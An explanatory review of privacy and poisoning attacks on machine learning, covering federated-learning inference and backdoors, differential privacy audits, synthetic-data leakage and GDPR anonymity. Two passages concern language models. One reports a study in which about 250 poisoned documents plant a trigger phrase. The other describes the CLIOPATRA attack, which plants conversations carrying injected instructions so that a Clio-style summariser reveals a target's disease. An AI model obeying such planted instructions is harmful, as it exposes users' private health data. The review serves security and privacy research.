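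The case for differential privacy is stronger when membership inference is also a concern. When four participants trained an image classifier together, an active attacker among them could tell records used in training from other records 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Norm bounding reduced this only to 74%. Local differential privacy with ε = 8.6 reduced it to 55%, and central differential privacy with ε = 5.8 reduced it to 52%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 82% to 68% and 69%, respectively.

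Neither local nor central differential privacy gave a usable defence against property inference. Local differential privacy hides the contribution of one photograph, but the attacker is looking for a trait that many of the photographs share. Central differential privacy should hide that trait, but with only ten participants, noise large enough to hide one of them also hides most of what the model needs to learn. At ε = 4.7, the model, which classified faces by gender, was right only 57% of the time. At ε = 8.1, its accuracy reached 83%, but the attack's success fell only from 87% to 85%.

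### When participants hold different features

In vertical federated learning, participants hold different data about the same people, whereas in the federated learning described so far they hold the same kind of data about different people. For example, a bank might have a person's transactions and an insurer that person's claims. Each participant turns its data into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and sends it to a server, which has the correct labels and combines the embeddings.

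Backdoors should be harder to plant in vertical federated learning, since a participant can't see or change the labels and controls only some of the features. In *BadVFL*, Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023) showed in the laboratory that a participant could still plant one. The attacker first uses a few labelled examples to guess the classes of the training records, then alters their own part of some records so that the server's model learns to misclassify inputs containing the trigger as the attacker's chosen class.

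In the main test, two participants each held half of every picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When the attacker altered 10% of the images in the target class, the backdoor succeeded 85% of the time and the model's ordinary accuracy fell from 81% to 77%. When the attacker altered 1%, the backdoor succeeded 61% of the time with no measurable loss of accuracy.

The attack's success depended heavily on when the attacker switched from guessing labels to poisoning. It succeeded 85% of the time when the switch came after 60 of the 100 training rounds, but only 35% of the time after 10 rounds and 37% after 90. The researchers could compare several switching points, but a real attacker would have to choose one during training. The attack also needs labelled examples, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

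In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that the result holds in practice. They argue that a participant wouldn't normally know what the model is for, let alone have labelled examples of its classes. They also ran nine attacks under identical conditions and averaged the results over different target classes. BadVFL succeeded only 15% of the time on CIFAR-10. On five more realistic datasets, its success rate ranged from 5% to 50%. The 50% was on a dataset with only two classes, where a random guess would do as well.

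These figures don't refute the original experiment, because Zhao and colleagues used one standard set-up for every attack and BadVFL is sensitive to its settings. But an attack that needs careful tuning and inside knowledge is a smaller threat than you would expect from the 85% figure. When Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker the labels, some of the other attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on realistic data, although the most effective ones produced embeddings that a server could easily recognise as abnormal.

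### Poisoning language models

An attacker has to join a federated learning project before poisoning its model. Language models learn from text collected across the web, so anyone who can publish a page may be able to get text into the training data. Many people assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that adding about 250 poisoned documents to the training data was enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This held for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the experiment does not show whether so few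 documents could teach a much larger model something more dangerous.

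## Defences and the gap between research and deployment

De Cristofaro's 2020 survey treats differential privacy as the leading defence for training data. It is the only one that comes with a proof. Encryption protects only confidentiality. Developers can also reduce overfitting, for instance with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, but De Cristofaro says only that this might weaken some membership inference attacks.

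Still, De Cristofaro wrote that on complex tasks, differential privacy settings that reduce accuracy only slightly provide "little effective privacy", and settings that provide strong privacy "result in useless models". He based this on experiments in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, in which Jayaraman and Evans (2019) trained logistic regression models and neural networks at a range of ε values, then attacked them with membership inference and attribute inference. When a model was accurate enough to use, its ε was so large that the guarantee was "essentially meaningless", although the attacks extracted fairly little.

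De Cristofaro's summary leaves out that last finding. A developer with an accurate model had no proof that it was safe, but the known attacks didn't show that it was unsafe. The guarantees might have been too pessimistic, or the attacks too weak.

The survey closes with three areas that needed more work. There were no good case studies of how severe attacks on deployed models were. Hardly anyone had worked out what the attacks meant for data protection law. And researchers usually tested defences on standard public datasets, which are a poor guide to how a defence performs in practice.

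### A differentially private language model

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with DP-SGD from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a given passage was in the training data could therefore become at most about 88% sure.

The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages:

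| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Private training may account for only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the factual accuracy of text written by the same three models. On one set of topics, VaultGemma averaged 43%, against 52% for Gemma 3 1B and 28% for GPT-2. On science topics, it averaged 39.5%, barely above GPT-2's 39.1%.

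In return, VaultGemma seems to memorise very little. Google's researchers took about a million training passages, gave the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested reproduced some of its training text.

However, the guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so someone whose medical history appears on many web pages gets weaker protection. Some documents entered the training mix up to seven times, and Google counts each copy separately. For a passage with seven copies, the guarantee could weaken to about ε = 14, which makes e^ε more than a million.

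VaultGemma shows that "useless" was too strong, at least for developers with enormous datasets. DP-SGD adds only enough noise to mask any one example, so the noise matters less in a larger batch. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, and Google trained it on 2,048 specialised chips. A hospital with 10,000 patient records can't use batches that large, so the 2020 judgement may still hold for many organisations with small, sensitive datasets.

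### Auditing a privacy claim

A value of ε is valid only if the code implements the algorithm it was calculated for. In a privacy audit, researchers attack the system to measure how much it actually leaks. They train the model many times, including a chosen record in about half of the runs. An attacker then examines the result of each run and guesses whether the record was included.

Suppose the attacker flags 30% of the runs with the record and 1% of the runs without it. If δ is close to zero, one record can raise the probability of a flag by a factor of at most e^ε. Here the factor is 30, so ε must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4. A developer who claimed ε = 2 would be wrong, because an attack that flags 1% of the runs without the record could then flag at most 7.4% of the runs with it.

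This calculation ignores sampling error. If the percentages came from only 100 runs of each kind, the true rates could plausibly be as close as 21% and 5.4%, and the audit would establish only that ε is at least 1.4. Auditors therefore need a great many runs. A low result doesn't prove that the system is private, since a better attack might have found more leakage.

Earlier audits came close to the theoretical ε only when the attacker could see inside the model and insert gradients during training. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) came fairly close with a black-box attacker. They chose starting parameters that favoured the attack, which is legitimate because DP-SGD's guarantee must hold for any starting point. With a theoretical ε of 10 and 1,000 training records, they measured 7.21 on handwritten digits and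 6.95 on CIFAR-10. On the full datasets, they measured 6.48 and 4.96.

These results suggest that weak attacks explained part of the gap that Jayaraman and Evans found. But an outsider doesn't normally choose a model's starting parameters, so a model in ordinary use may leak much less than these figures imply.

### When developers shuffle

The standard proof for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record has a small, independent chance of entering each batch. Many developers instead shuffle the data and split it into fixed-size batches because this is faster, but still report the ε for Poisson sampling. Shuffling uses every record exactly once in each pass, which leaves the attacker with less uncertainty. Nobody yet knows how to calculate a tight ε for this procedure.

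Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, which De Cristofaro co-wrote and which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2026. They took 101 combinations of settings from two papers, one on image classifiers and one on language models. In two-thirds of the settings, they found substantially more leakage than the claimed ε allowed. The largest gap for each of four datasets was:

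| Dataset | Claimed ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sentences (MNLI) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Conversations (Persona-Chat) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| Photographs of places (Places-365) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 6.24 | 6.39 |

These figures come from a simplified version of DP-SGD and an attacker who controls every record's gradient, which would ruin a real model. The researchers also audited working classifiers with weaker attackers. One attacker could insert gradients only for the target record and the last record in each batch. On a clothing classifier with a claimed ε of 1, this attacker measured an ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 records, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. When an attacker could insert only the target's gradient, the measured ε never exceeded the claimed one.

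Small coding mistakes can make the leakage worse. Some programs group records into batches and then shuffle the batches instead of the records, so each record always shares a batch with the same others. In the simplified set-up with a claimed ε of 0.1, this mistake raised the measured ε from 0.09 to 1.00. Annamalai and colleagues found the same ordering in 290 files of public code, about 2.6% of those they counted, although that code was for training without privacy protection.

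Differential privacy promises protection against every attacker, so a developer can't defend a wrong ε by pointing out that the audit used a strong attacker, even though an outsider might struggle to exploit the error. VaultGemma's developers used a close approximation of Poisson sampling and a privacy analysis designed for it, so their ε doesn't have this flaw.

### Synthetic data as a product

An auditor can test a claimed ε, but many companies that sell synthetic data don't claim one. In his survey of synthetic data, De Cristofaro advises against treating it as a general way to make sensitive records safe to share. He considers it useful in particular cases, such as when a bank wants to test software without touching its production data or a government agency wants to let citizens extract broad statistics.

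De Cristofaro thinks a generative model trained without differential privacy, or with a very large ε, offers little safety. Differentially private training protects people by hiding outliers, so anyone who wants synthetic data for detecting fraud or enlarging an under-represented group must choose between privacy and utility. The choice is less stark when the rare cases have something in common, because a pattern of fraud that appears in 500 records can survive the noise that hides a unique one.

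Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) examined how companies protect privacy in synthetic data in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published in 2025. Eleven of the twelve companies they reviewed claimed to comply with data protection laws. All twelve used tests or filters that mostly measured how similar synthetic records were to real ones, and five offered no differentially private training.

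The tests are meant to check that synthetic records resemble the training records no more closely than other people's real records do. The company sets some real records aside before training. It then measures the distance from each synthetic record, and from each record it set aside, to the nearest training record, and compares the 5th percentiles of the two sets of distances. The synthetic dataset passes if its 5th percentile is at least as large. A second test counts exact copies, and a third divides the distance to the nearest record by the distance to the second nearest.

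Vendors have practical reasons to prefer similarity scores to differential privacy, which takes specialist knowledge to build into a product. Similarity scores are easy to calculate and give clients something concrete to show as evidence of compliance. The European Commission also used similarity metrics to assess synthetic data made from cancer patients' records.

Passing the tests is weak evidence that any one person's data is protected. Out of 1,000 synthetic records, 40 could be near-copies of real people's records, and the dataset would still pass the distance test if the other 960 were far enough from the real data. The scores also leak information, because the software calculates them from the real data without adding noise. Suppose an attacker submits a dataset for testing, then submits it again with Neil's record added. If the share of exact copies rises, Neil's record was in the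 training data. If the attacker doesn't know Neil's diagnosis, they can try each possible value until one matches. In the experiments, this method was right every time.

Ganev and De Cristofaro also built an attack called ReconSyn, which recovers records the attacker doesn't already know. The attacker generates synthetic datasets from one trained model, uses their similarity scores to identify records that match real ones, and then searches for more. Across five kinds of model and five datasets, ReconSyn recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data, with no false matches. Differentially private training didn't stop it, because every similarity score is computed using the original data.

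ReconSyn needs repeated access to the scores, so it doesn't threaten a company that publishes one dataset and keeps the scores to itself. Ganev and De Cristofaro doubt that vendors will stop providing the scores, because clients would then have to trust vendors' claims of compliance. Adding noise to the scores would help, but each new dataset would use up more of the privacy budget, which conflicts with the unlimited data that vendors advertise.

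### Anonymity under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a vendor that can call its product anonymous avoids many obligations. Whether a person is identifiable under the law depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, "such as singling out". In 2020, De Cristofaro could find only one paper, by Cohen and Nissim, that connected singling out with privacy attacks.

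A working party of European regulators had set out three risks in 2014, which *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) summarises:

- Singling out means isolating the records that identify a person.
- Linkability means connecting two records about the same person or group.
- Inference means deducing one attribute from others with significant probability.

*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) pairs each risk with an attack. It pairs singling out with differencing attacks, such as comparing the scores with and without one person's record, linkability with membership inference, and inference with attribute inference. If an attack succeeds, the company hasn't dealt with the corresponding risk.

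They also want regulators to judge the model and not just one dataset it generates. Vendors used to generate a single synthetic dataset and discard the model, but many now let customers query the model directly, generate as much data as they like, and ask for particular kinds of records. A single dataset that looks harmless is therefore poor evidence of what an attacker could learn from thousands.

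Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that differential privacy can address all three risks in suitable circumstances and that similarity tests are unlikely to meet the legal standard. However, differential privacy doesn't hide correlations across the whole population, so it addresses inference only if the legal definition of that risk is limited to what a person's own record adds. Regulators have not yet settled this with specific guidance on synthetic data.

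Companies also rely on informal protections when they publish summaries of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, uses language models to remove personal details from conversations with Claude, group similar conversations and summarise each group. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on a local copy of Clio. The targets were 100 invented medical conversations, mixed with 1,000 real chats from a public dataset. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, had a list of possible diseases, could read the summaries, and could add 49 conversations. The added conversations imitated the target's so that Clio would group them together, and they contained instructions to reveal the disease. In one test, the attacker answered only when a summary named a disease. With Claude models running the system, they answered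 for 17% of targets and were always right. With Qwen models, they answered for 65% and made one mistake. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, the figure for Claude fell to 2%. The main tests left out Clio's final automated privacy check, which the researchers tested separately and found unreliable. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that outside auditors had failed to re-identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider outside researchers who might plant conversations. Their experiment took no real user's data, but it shows that several layers of informal protection can fail together.

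### Privacy washing

In March 2025, De Cristofaro and three others organised a seminar on privacy washing at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Privacy washing means using privacy technology to make a harmful or leaky system look protective. In the seminar report, *PETs and AI*, De Cristofaro, Shrishak and colleagues give the example of Apple's plan, since withdrawn, to scan photographs on people's phones when they uploaded them to iCloud. Another example is targeted advertising that appears to protect personal data while increasing the threats to privacy. This concern is broader than that of the 2020 survey, which was about what models leak. A company could prevent every leak and still use the model to profile or discriminate against people.

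One working group at the seminar, of which De Cristofaro was not a member, discussed how to detect fake privacy technologies. It identified four kinds of failure:

- **Mismatch:** the technology doesn't address the threat that the company says it addresses.
- **Overestimation:** the company exaggerates how much protection the technology provides.
- **Wrong implementation:** the code departs from the design, for example through flawed randomness.
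- **Wrong configuration:** the settings are too weak, such as an excessive ε or a short encryption key.

The group proposed that companies publish a "privacy card", a short standard document with the information an outsider needs to check a claim. Each claim would have to specify the threat model, the technology and the degree of protection. The group would consider a vague claim that doesn't describe an attacker enough reason to call the system fake.

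Vendors that rely on similarity tests would have trouble completing such a card, because the tests don't define an attacker. The developer of a differentially private model could state ε and δ, but a useful card would also need to include whether the guarantee covers a passage or a person and how the code selects batches. The group wanted either open code or a reproducible test so that others could check the answers. Even an accurate card wouldn't settle whether the system should exist, and another group at the seminar concluded that privacy technology can't fix a system whose purpose is harmful.
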